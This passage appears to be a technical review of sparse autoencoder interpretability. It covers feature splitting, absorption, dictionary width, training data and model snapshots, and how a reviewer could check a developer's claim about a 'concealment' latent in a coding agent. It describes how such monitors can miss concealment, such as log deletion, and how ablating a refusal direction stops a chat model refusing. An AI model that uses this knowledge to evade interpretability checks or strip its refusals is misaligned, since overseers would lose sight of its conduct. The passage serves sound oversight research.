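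A wider dictionary can also have latents for things that a narrower one misses altogether. Anthropic later trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues note that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

A wider dictionary can also merge latents, which researchers call composition. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, so that a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two, so training favours the combined latents even though the model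 represents colour and shape separately.

The fourth effect, absorption, is harder to notice because the original latent seems to survive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a simple classifier used to detect a first letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Ablation no longer had a significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

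Absorption has the same cause as composition. The word "short" always starts with S, so activating one latent that contributes both properties is sparser than activating two. In synthetic data with four independent features, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only if another did, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing wherever the latent for the specific one fired.

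Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The exact rates are uncertain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they depend on three hand-set thresholds and come with no estimate of false positives. Chanin and colleagues think the rates are too low, because their measure ignores cases in which the general latent still fires weakly or several latents take over together. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cover both cases.

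For a safety claim, absorption could mean that a concealment latent fires on most kinds of concealment but not when a model deletes a log file, because the dictionary has a separate latent for deleting logs. The examples that activate the concealment latent most strongly would all fit its label, so they wouldn't show that it misses log deletion.

### How rare can a concept be and still get a latent?

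Anthropic measured how the rarity of a concept affects whether it has its own latent. For 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each, it gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming the concept and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly. A person then judged whether the explanation of any of them singled out that concept. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

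1 / (number of live latents)

Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were live, meaning that they fired at least once, so its frequency threshold was a little less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens. Many concepts still had no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic found latents for only about 60% of them.

By this rule, a reviewer's dictionary with 131,072 live latents would have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs about seven times per million tokens. For the same chance with a concept that occurs once per million tokens, it would need roughly a million live latents. But the rule comes from concepts with one-word names, which Anthropic counted by searching text for the word. Concealment has no such word, so the reviewer can use the rule only for a rough estimate. Even if the dictionary has no latent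 for a concept, its reconstruction can still contain the information. For example, a dictionary without a latent for New York City could combine latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. They assume that activations are sparse sums of true features and that no two features always occur together. An SAE of width m with the right sparsity and a low enough error then recovers every feature i for which

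pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the feature's frequency, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C doesn't depend on the width. Widening the dictionary lowers T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer features, but only slowly. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows as √m, so a dictionary four times as wide guarantees only twice as many. The SAEs in Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

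### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to separate latents with new information from those that repackage old information. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and turned narrower SAEs into wider ones in three steps:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, they found the highest decoder cosine with any latent in the narrower one. Latents below the threshold of 0.7 counted as novel, and the rest as reconstruction latents.
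2. They added the novel latents to the narrower SAE one by one, without removing anything.
3. They linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the narrower SAE above the threshold. Each connected group then changed places as a whole, with the wider SAE's members replacing the narrower SAE's.

Swapping whole groups avoids counting the same information twice. At the end of the third step, the narrower SAE has become the wider one.

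Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smallest SAE was therefore missing information, and its latents were not simply broader versions of the larger SAE's.

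The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the wider SAE represented similar content with fewer active latents. The main text reports that the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but an appendix reports that they generally made it worse. Some groups linked one latent in the wider SAE to several in the narrower one, as expected if that latent were a composition of them.

Most of the missing counterparts in this comparison were due to the difference in width. When two GPT-2 SAEs had the same width, 94% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the other dictionary. A reviewer who trains a dictionary at half the developer's width could therefore miss many latents that a dictionary of the same width as the developer's would contain.

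### Taking a latent apart

Leask and colleagues tested for composition more directly with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether breakdowns like this made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

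The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a similarly narrow SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its nearest neighbour from such an SAE, then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So a narrow dictionary may use several broader latents to represent what a wide dictionary puts into one Einstein latent.

This doesn't prove that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Also, an SAE trained on any set of directions will return some sparse breakdown, whether or not the model uses that breakdown.

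Narrow dictionaries have mixed latents too. When two features often occur together, a dictionary with too few latents can merge them, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE that fired on both mentions of mathematical transforms and questions about the Transformers films. Their widest SAE had separate latents for the two. So neither a wider nor a narrower dictionary is always closer to the model's real features.

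*MetaSAEs* (2026) tries to prevent mixed latents by penalising an SAE during training if its latents are easy to decompose. In one example, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too".

### When width decides the verdict

A composite latent's direction lies between the directions of its parts. If the directions for blue (b) and square (s) are perpendicular and have length 1, the composite's direction is (b + s)/√2, and its cosine with each part is

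1/√2 ≈ 0.707

A composite of n equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of 1/√n with each part. For two parts, the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.7. If the composite also includes size as a third part, the cosine falls to 1/√3, or about 0.577, which is below the threshold.

Suppose the developer's dictionary has a "blue" latent. A reviewer whose dictionary has latents for combinations of colour and shape would report a match, while one with a wider dictionary that also splits by size would report a failure, even though the model and the feature were the same. These results would also depend on the relative strength of the combined parts and the cosines between them. If the square part of a "blue square" latent were 5% stronger than the blue part, the latent's cosine with blue would fall to 0.69. But if the three parts of a colour, shape and size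 latent had cosines of 0.25 with each other, its cosine with each part would rise to 0.707.

Splitting and absorption can have the opposite effect, leaving the direction unchanged while changing when a latent fires. Suvorikova and colleagues model splitting as several narrow latents that share the broad latent's direction but divide its inputs among them. The decoder cosine is then 1 for every narrow latent, but the activation similarity is

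ρ = √(share of the broad latent's energy that the narrow latent covers)

where energy is mean squared activation. A narrow latent that covers half of the energy has an activation similarity of 0.71, and one that covers a tenth has 0.32. The formula also applies to a general latent that has lost some of its cases to absorption. If it has lost 20% of its energy, its direction still matches perfectly and its activation similarity is 0.89. A reviewer who compares only directions could therefore confirm a concealment latent without noticing that it is silent on an important kind of concealment.

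### Do wider dictionaries keep their broad latents?

Peng and colleagues challenge the idea that features keep dividing as dictionaries grow. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When matched by activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66% for the two models.

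They also predict that a broad latent lost at medium widths should return once the dictionary has room for both it and its narrower versions. In one case, the best latent for detecting words starting with "a" got worse as width grew, then improved at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents fire in the narrower SAEs, so much of the splitting in that case came from letting too few latents fire (an L0 that was too low).

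This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds, if wide dictionaries keep the common latents and add many rarer ones that don't repeat well. Peng and colleagues measured how much of a narrow dictionary survives in wider ones, while Paulo and Belrose measured how much of a wide dictionary reappears in another of the same width. If language models behave like embedding models, a reviewer who must guess the width should err toward a wider dictionary and allow more active latents.

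A different response is to change the training loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Gemma 2 2B with nested widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Apart from a term that trains dead latents, its loss adds up the error at every width:

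loss = Σ over nested widths m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the others, so they have to cover broad features. If a "female names" latent left "Lily" to a specialised latent outside its group, the smaller reconstruction would be worse on that name.

At an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

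| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they improved or held steady on most tests as width increased across three sizes, whereas other types often got worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supports this with synthetic data, on which Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best even though they reconstructed their inputs poorly. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds parent and child latents into the SAE and reports even better results on measures of feature splitting and absorption.

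Matryoshka training therefore greatly reduces absorption, at least for first letters, where researchers know the right answer. These tests measure the quality of one dictionary, so they don't show whether two Matryoshka SAEs would learn the same concealment latent. Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that broad latents stay active when a description becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun in "yellow shovel". Some of the original latents were no longer active, although the SAEs, from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, had been trained with a Matryoshka loss. This may not be a flaw in the SAEs, because the language model itself may represent the noun differently after an adjective.

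### Comparing one latent with several

A reviewer who finds no single match for the developer's latent can compare it with a group of narrower latents or with a broader one, or train another dictionary at the developer's width.

If the developer's latent has split, the fairest comparison is with all the narrower latents together. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, the narrower latents' contributions add up exactly to the broad latent's, so the group fires on the same inputs and has the same effect when ablated. But the group has to cover everything in the developer's claim. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, pairs a latent for descriptions of making weapons or drugs in Anthropic's 1-million-latent SAE with one for making drugs in the 34-million-latent SAE. A reviewer who found only the drug latent would still need to find latents for making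 weapons.

With composites, averaging the directions of the group can recover the shared part. Suppose there are three shapes and three sizes, all perpendicular and equally strong, and the reviewer averages every latent that includes blue:

| Latents that include blue | Cosine of one latent with blue | Cosine of the average with blue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (colour and shape) | 0.707 | 0.866 |
| 9 (colour, shape and size) | 0.577 | 0.775 |

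The nine latents pass the 0.7 threshold together, though none passes alone. As a group, they fire exactly when something is blue. However, ablating them removes shape and size as well as colour, so the group could support a claim that the feature was active, but not one about its effect on behaviour.

A group of latents often matches a human concept better than a single latent does. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE latents from CLIP, a model of images and text, with attributes that people had labelled in bird photographs. Groups of up to three latents matched the attributes better than single latents in all four types of SAE. Part of this gain is expected, because a group has more ways to fit the labels.

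The same flexibility can make a false claim appear confirmed. Among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average of the 10 closest to the developer's direction has a cosine of about 0.19 with it. Averaging the closest 100 raises the cosine to 0.47, and averaging the closest 400 raises it to 0.69, because their small components along the developer's direction add up while their other components largely cancel out. A group of three features that passes the threshold is therefore meaningful evidence, but a group of 400 could do nearly as well by chance. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so smaller groups could pass by chance too.

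A reviewer can limit the size of the group of latents by using Chanin and colleagues' test for splitting. They trained a classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as part of a split only if it raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. For the letter L, adding a second latent helped because one latent fired on capital L and the other on lowercase l. A reviewer can choose the group on one set of texts and score it on another, applying the same size limit to a null baseline. If the reviewer adds latents after seeing which examples the group missed, they need to test the new group on fresh texts before counting it as a match.

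If the developer claims a latent for concealment and the reviewer finds one for deception in general, the reviewer's latent should fire on the concealment examples, but it will also fire on other kinds of deception. This supports only the weaker claim that the model represents deception, unless something else in the dictionary, such as a second latent or a consistent difference in activation strength, separates concealment from the rest.

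Training at the developer's own width avoids most of these choices, but the reviewer should match the number of live latents as well as the nominal width, because many latents can be dead. In Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly two thirds were. If the developer doesn't disclose either number, the reviewer can train SAEs at several widths and report the result for each. A latent that matches at only one of five widths had five chances to match by luck, so the reviewer should also compute the null baseline across all five.

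## What if the reviewer's data or training recipe differs from the developer's?

Besides width, a reviewer may have to guess how much text the developer's SAE was trained on, what kind of text it was, how the training code filtered the activations, and which snapshot of the model produced them. The SAE's latents depend on all of these settings. Most studies change one at a time, on small open models, but a real reviewer might get several wrong at once.

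### The amount of text

In the most direct test of how much text an SAE needs, Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They collected activations in a buffer as each model processed web text, then trained on a random 1%, 5%, 10% or all of them, for budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations. They compared each smaller run with the 500-million reference using Paulo and Belrose's two matchings.

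In this table, a latent has an agreed partner if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same reference latent. A strict match also requires both cosines to be above 0.7.

| Model | SAE type | Agreed partner, 5M | Agreed partner, 50M | Strict match, 5M | Strict match, 25M | Strict match, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 76% | 85% | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 67% | 83% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
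| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 70% | 82% | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66% | 85% | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 74% | 80% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47% | 69% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Reconstruction hardly changed over the same range. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserved was on average only 0.007 lower at 5 million activations than at 500 million.

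An agreed partner is weak evidence of a shared feature unless the two latents' directions are also close. At 5 million activations, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma had an agreed partner, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.454, an angle of about 63 degrees. In one ReLU pair with an average cosine below 0.2, the small SAE's latent responded to the word "average" and to statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives followed by words like "than".

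Even the partner figures may be too high, since the runs may have shared starting weights. It is unclear whether the small runs lacked data or training time. The paper says that every run took the same number of optimisation steps, but also that the code used each activation only once. At 2,048 activations per batch, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true of the same stream of text.

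Detecting a concept can take much less training data than a strict match does. Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well the best single latent detected a given concept. The small runs came close to the reference and sometimes beat it. A reviewer with little data could therefore find a latent that detects concealment well but points in a noticeably different direction from the developer's.

### The kind of text

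Changing the training text can reduce the overlap between two dictionaries more than changing the seed does. On GPT-2, two TopK dictionaries trained on the same text from different seeds shared about 55% of their latents. Dictionaries trained from the same seed on different web collections shared only 24% to 29%. A dictionary trained on simple synthetic stories shared 6% to 15% of its latents with those trained on web text.

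Refusal is an example of how a difference in training data can affect a safety claim. A chat model's "refusal direction" is the contrastive vector between harmful and harmless requests. Erasing it stops the model from refusing, so the model clearly uses it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested whether SAEs find this direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. It compared two ReLU SAEs with the same layer, width and settings, each trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

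The chat SAE had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to rebuild the refusal direction as accurately as the chat SAE did with one. Its closest single latent fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" and probably represented harm in general. This is probably because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests. The failure would be hard to detect from average reconstruction quality, since the Pile SAE still explained 75% of the variance on chat text, compared with 81% for the chat SAE.

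If a developer had reported the chat SAE's refusal latent, a reviewer who trained an SAE on the Pile, even on the same model, would probably have failed to find it. An SAE trained on the *base* model (the version before post-training) with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

The study trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so the random seed may explain part of the difference. But *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found an effect in the same direction on Gemma. Further training of Gemma Scope SAEs on chat text raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98, while average prediction loss stayed similar.

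A reviewer testing a claim about concealment by a coding agent should therefore include agent transcripts in the dictionary's training text, ideally ones in which the agent conceals something.

The sampling method also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which prefers activations far from those already chosen. In the 5-million sample from Gemma, farthest-point sampling raised the average length of the activation vectors by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well than those trained on random samples, but their latents got better automated explanation scores in 79% of comparisons. Clear explanations are therefore not evidence that the reviewer's sample resembles the developer's.

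A reviewer who can't get the developer's text could train on text the model generates itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only a start-of-text token, collected roughly 100 million tokens of its output, and trained TopK SAEs on the result. On Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on this text from two different seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on three datasets of instructions and answers. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text was clearly better than only one of the three datasets. It had no advantage over web text. On five other models, the better of two web collections always gave more matches than the model's own text.

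These figures compare dictionaries trained from two seeds on the same text, so they don't measure how well a dictionary trained on generated text would match one trained on the developer's. Generated text is practical because the developer and the reviewer could both sample it from the same model without the developer disclosing any data. But text generated from an empty prompt would rarely show an agent hiding a mistake.

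### Preprocessing

An SAE's code may centre the activations, rescale them or drop unusual ones before training, and these steps can change which latents the SAE learns. In language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have huge activations in a few dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied how these values affect SAEs in ten models. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

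A TopK SAE can reconstruct one strong direction equally well in many ways. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (6, 0, 0). One latent along PC1 can reconstruct it with a value of 6. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a value of 5, also work because their second components cancel. Another seed might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Each latent in one pair has a cosine of only 0.36 with each latent in the other, so none of them match.

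The example also shows why such latents seem important. If a researcher ablates one of them, nothing cancels its partner's sideways component, and the resulting error can badly disturb the model. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that the 50 latents whose ablation most harmed prediction reappeared in another run only 5% to 11% of the time, compared with 47% to 63% for the dictionary as a whole.

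In the affected models, removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Penalizing the size of latent activations also helped, since one latent at 6 incurs a smaller penalty than two at 5. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%. ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, and at least 95% of their top 50 reappeared in every model tested.

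Preprocessing does not remove seed dependence in general, because the share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. Only about 1% of the latents divided up PC1. Anthropic picked its latents with contrasting text pairs, so a concealment latent is unlikely to be among that 1%. The risk that a latent is among them is greater when a developer picks it because ablating it has a large effect.

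A reviewer who has the developer's decoder direction can check for this by squaring its cosine with PC1. Latents with a squared cosine below about 0.01 reappeared at the normal rate, those with intermediate values reappeared at most 2.6% of the time, and the rare latents above 0.6 reappeared in every run.

Massive activations also make explained variance misleading. One set of SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. A reviewer could therefore match the developer's reported explained variance and still have a much worse dictionary.

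Developers don't always describe these steps fully. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, drops activations with extreme lengths but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of activations and brought the error outside PC1 close to the total error, so the choice of cutoff mattered little here. Dropping only the first token is less reliable. It cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

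### A different snapshot

Sometimes even the developer trains its dictionary on a different snapshot of the model than the one its claim is about. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents like those in the model's pretraining data. It then applied this SAE to chat conversations with post-trained versions of the model.

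An SAE trained on a base model can work on the chat version because post-training often changes a model's activations only modestly. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs trained on base models to reconstruct the chat versions' activations. On Mistral-7B, the chat model predicted text almost as well with the base SAE's reconstructions as with those of an SAE trained on the chat model. However, the base SAE explained less of the variance (61% instead of 69%) and used more latents per token.

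Kissane and colleagues got similar results on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually much between the base and chat models. Transfer also failed on tokens with extremely long activation vectors. They left these tokens, fewer than 1% of the total, out of most of their tests. A reviewer who didn't filter them out might blame the change of snapshot for a failure caused by preprocessing.

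The layer can matter as well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, which generates text by diffusion. SAEs trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at layers 1 to 23 but not at layer 27, the deepest tested.

Good prediction after reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE fits the model well, though. In *Llama Scope* (2024), inserting the reconstruction from an SAE trained on the base model raised the prediction loss of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.162 and that of its chat version by only 0.090. The smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the SAE fits the chat model better, because the chat model's task may be less sensitive to errors.

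For a claim about one latent, it matters more whether the latent still fires on the same tokens. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained base SAEs on six models at three depths each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. They then ran both models on identical text. The two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on typically 13% to 17% of tokens. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

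Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 latents in one Gemma 2 2B SAE that most strongly distinguished harmful requests in the chat model, then did the same for the base model. Only five latents were in both groups. Removing a direction built from the chat group cut the share of safe responses from nearly all to about a tenth, although that direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.51. Removing the direction built from the base group still left about 70% of responses safe.

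A decoder direction can persist through post-training while the latent's role changes. Finding matching directions across snapshots is evidence that the direction exists, but not that the label still fits or that the latent fires in the same situations. Post-training snapshots of the same model may differ less than a base model and its chat version do, but Anthropic found that the causal effects of latents often changed even during post-training.

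The contrast is greater between snapshots from different points in pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained dictionaries on Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into scores for the next token. A dictionary trained on the last snapshot failed on early ones.

A developer can run its old SAE on the new snapshot to separate changes in the model from the effects of retraining the SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a fixed SAE on Gemma 3 1B, so any difference in the latents' activity comes from the model. If a reviewer trains a new dictionary on the released model, both the model and the dictionary differ from the ones the developer used. Starting from the developer's SAE would take less training, since Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral SAE to the chat model with only 5 million tokens. But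 the adapted SAE would inherit the developer's latents, so finding one of them there would be weak evidence for the developer's claim.

### What makes two runs independent?

Two dictionaries can agree because both reflect the model or because their training runs shared something else, such as a random seed. Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose warned that these matches probably depended on the seed that all Gemma Scope dictionaries reportedly share.

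A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each trained decoder direction has a cosine of c with its starting direction s, and whatever else the two runs learned is unrelated. If s, u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the two trained directions are

d₁ = cs + √(1 − c²)u and d₂ = cs + √(1 − c²)v

and their cosine is c². For the SAE whose latents had an average cosine of 0.895 with their starting points, this gives about 0.80. Two such dictionaries would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even if they had learned nothing in common. For the SAE whose median was 0.231, the shared start would contribute only about 0.05.

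A reviewer who can see the index numbers of the developer's latents can check whether the two dictionaries started from the same weights. If the starting weights were unrelated, an average of at most about one matched pair in the whole dictionary should share an index by chance, whatever the dictionary's width. Hundreds of such pairs would mean the runs probably started from the same weights.

Shared code can cause agreement in less visible ways. Two runs of the same program use the same loss, filters and rules for restarting dead latents, so they can produce the same error. For example, if a sparsity penalty pulls a latent away from the true direction, both runs may converge to the same wrong direction, and changing the seed won't reveal the error.

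Training both SAEs on the same text has a similar effect, because both may learn a pattern that is common in that text but unimportant to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so agreement on the trained GPT-2 can't come from the text alone. But a latent might still appear only when SAEs are trained on that text, so training on different text is a stronger test.

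A match between two dictionaries is weaker evidence when something shared by both training runs could have produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent that reflects the model would reappear in 80% of new dictionaries, while one that is an accident of training would reappear in 5% of independent runs. A match is then 16 times as likely for the real latent as for the accident. If a shared starting point raises the accident's chance to 40%, a match is only twice as likely for the real latent.

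Changing everything at once avoids shared causes but makes a failed match hard to interpret. Suppose a real latent would survive a new seed 75% of the time, new text 50%, different preprocessing 90% and a different snapshot 80%, and that these effects are independent. It would survive all four changes only 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 27% of the time. The match would then usually fail even though the developer was right, and the reviewer could not tell from the failure which change was responsible.

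The reviewer can identify some causes of a failed match by training more dictionaries, each differing from their own in one respect. If most of the reviewer's latents reappear with a new seed but not with new training text, the difference in text is the more likely cause. This doesn't settle why a particular latent failed to match, since it may be much more or less stable than average. Each additional difference between the developer's and reviewer's recipes makes a match more convincing, but it also makes a failed match less informative.

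## What does a match confirm?

Suppose the reviewer trains a new dictionary with an unrelated seed and different text, and it still contains a latent close to the developer's concealment latent in direction and in when it fires. This is good evidence that the direction is reproducible, but hardly any evidence that it represents concealment, because a mislabelled latent is about as likely to reappear as a correctly labelled one. A match also doesn't show that the model uses the direction for anything.

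Developers also support their claims with automatic explanations and benchmark scores. Control experiments show that a match can rule out some errors that these explanations and scores miss.

### Models with random weights

A common way to check a label is to ask a language model to predict from it where the latent fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested whether good scores on this task require a model that has learned anything. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions:

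- One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix.
- Another did the same but kept the trained weights that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into tokens at the output.
- A third used the model's own starting weights from before training.
- As a negative control, the researchers kept the trained weights but fed the model a fresh random vector at every token, so the same word never looked the same twice.

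On Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the negative control scored near chance. The random versions did worse on the smallest models.

One likely reason is that text has sparse structure of its own, since most words are rare. In toy experiments, random layers preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, and such a latent is easy to explain. The researchers also measured how many different tokens accounted for each latent's activity. This number grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A reviewer can apply the same measure to a safety latent. Concealment takes many forms, so if two or three words account for most of a "concealment" latent's activity, the label is probably wrong.

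Stability across seeds separates trained from random models much better than explanation scores do. In the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, latents could still get high explanation scores even though few of them reappeared under new seeds. A match is therefore better evidence than a good explanation that a latent reflects something the model learned. Part of the drop in stability may be due to the dictionaries' limited size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, so if most latents stood for single tokens, the seed could determine which tokens got one.

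A latent can also be stable without being abstract. In the trained GPT-2, stable latents ranged from single words to broad concepts. They tended to have clearer explanations, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable latents. So a match slightly raises the chance that some simple explanation fits the latent, but that explanation may not be the developer's.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

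Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B under three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, so the SAE can learn only when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
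- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random starting values, so the SAE can learn only the thresholds and what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on standard tests. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

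| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that frozen SAEs nearly match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. This comparison somewhat favours the frozen SAEs because it uses the best variant for each test, with the probing score coming from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three seeds each. Training helps, but by much less than one would expect if these tests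 measured whether an SAE had found real features.

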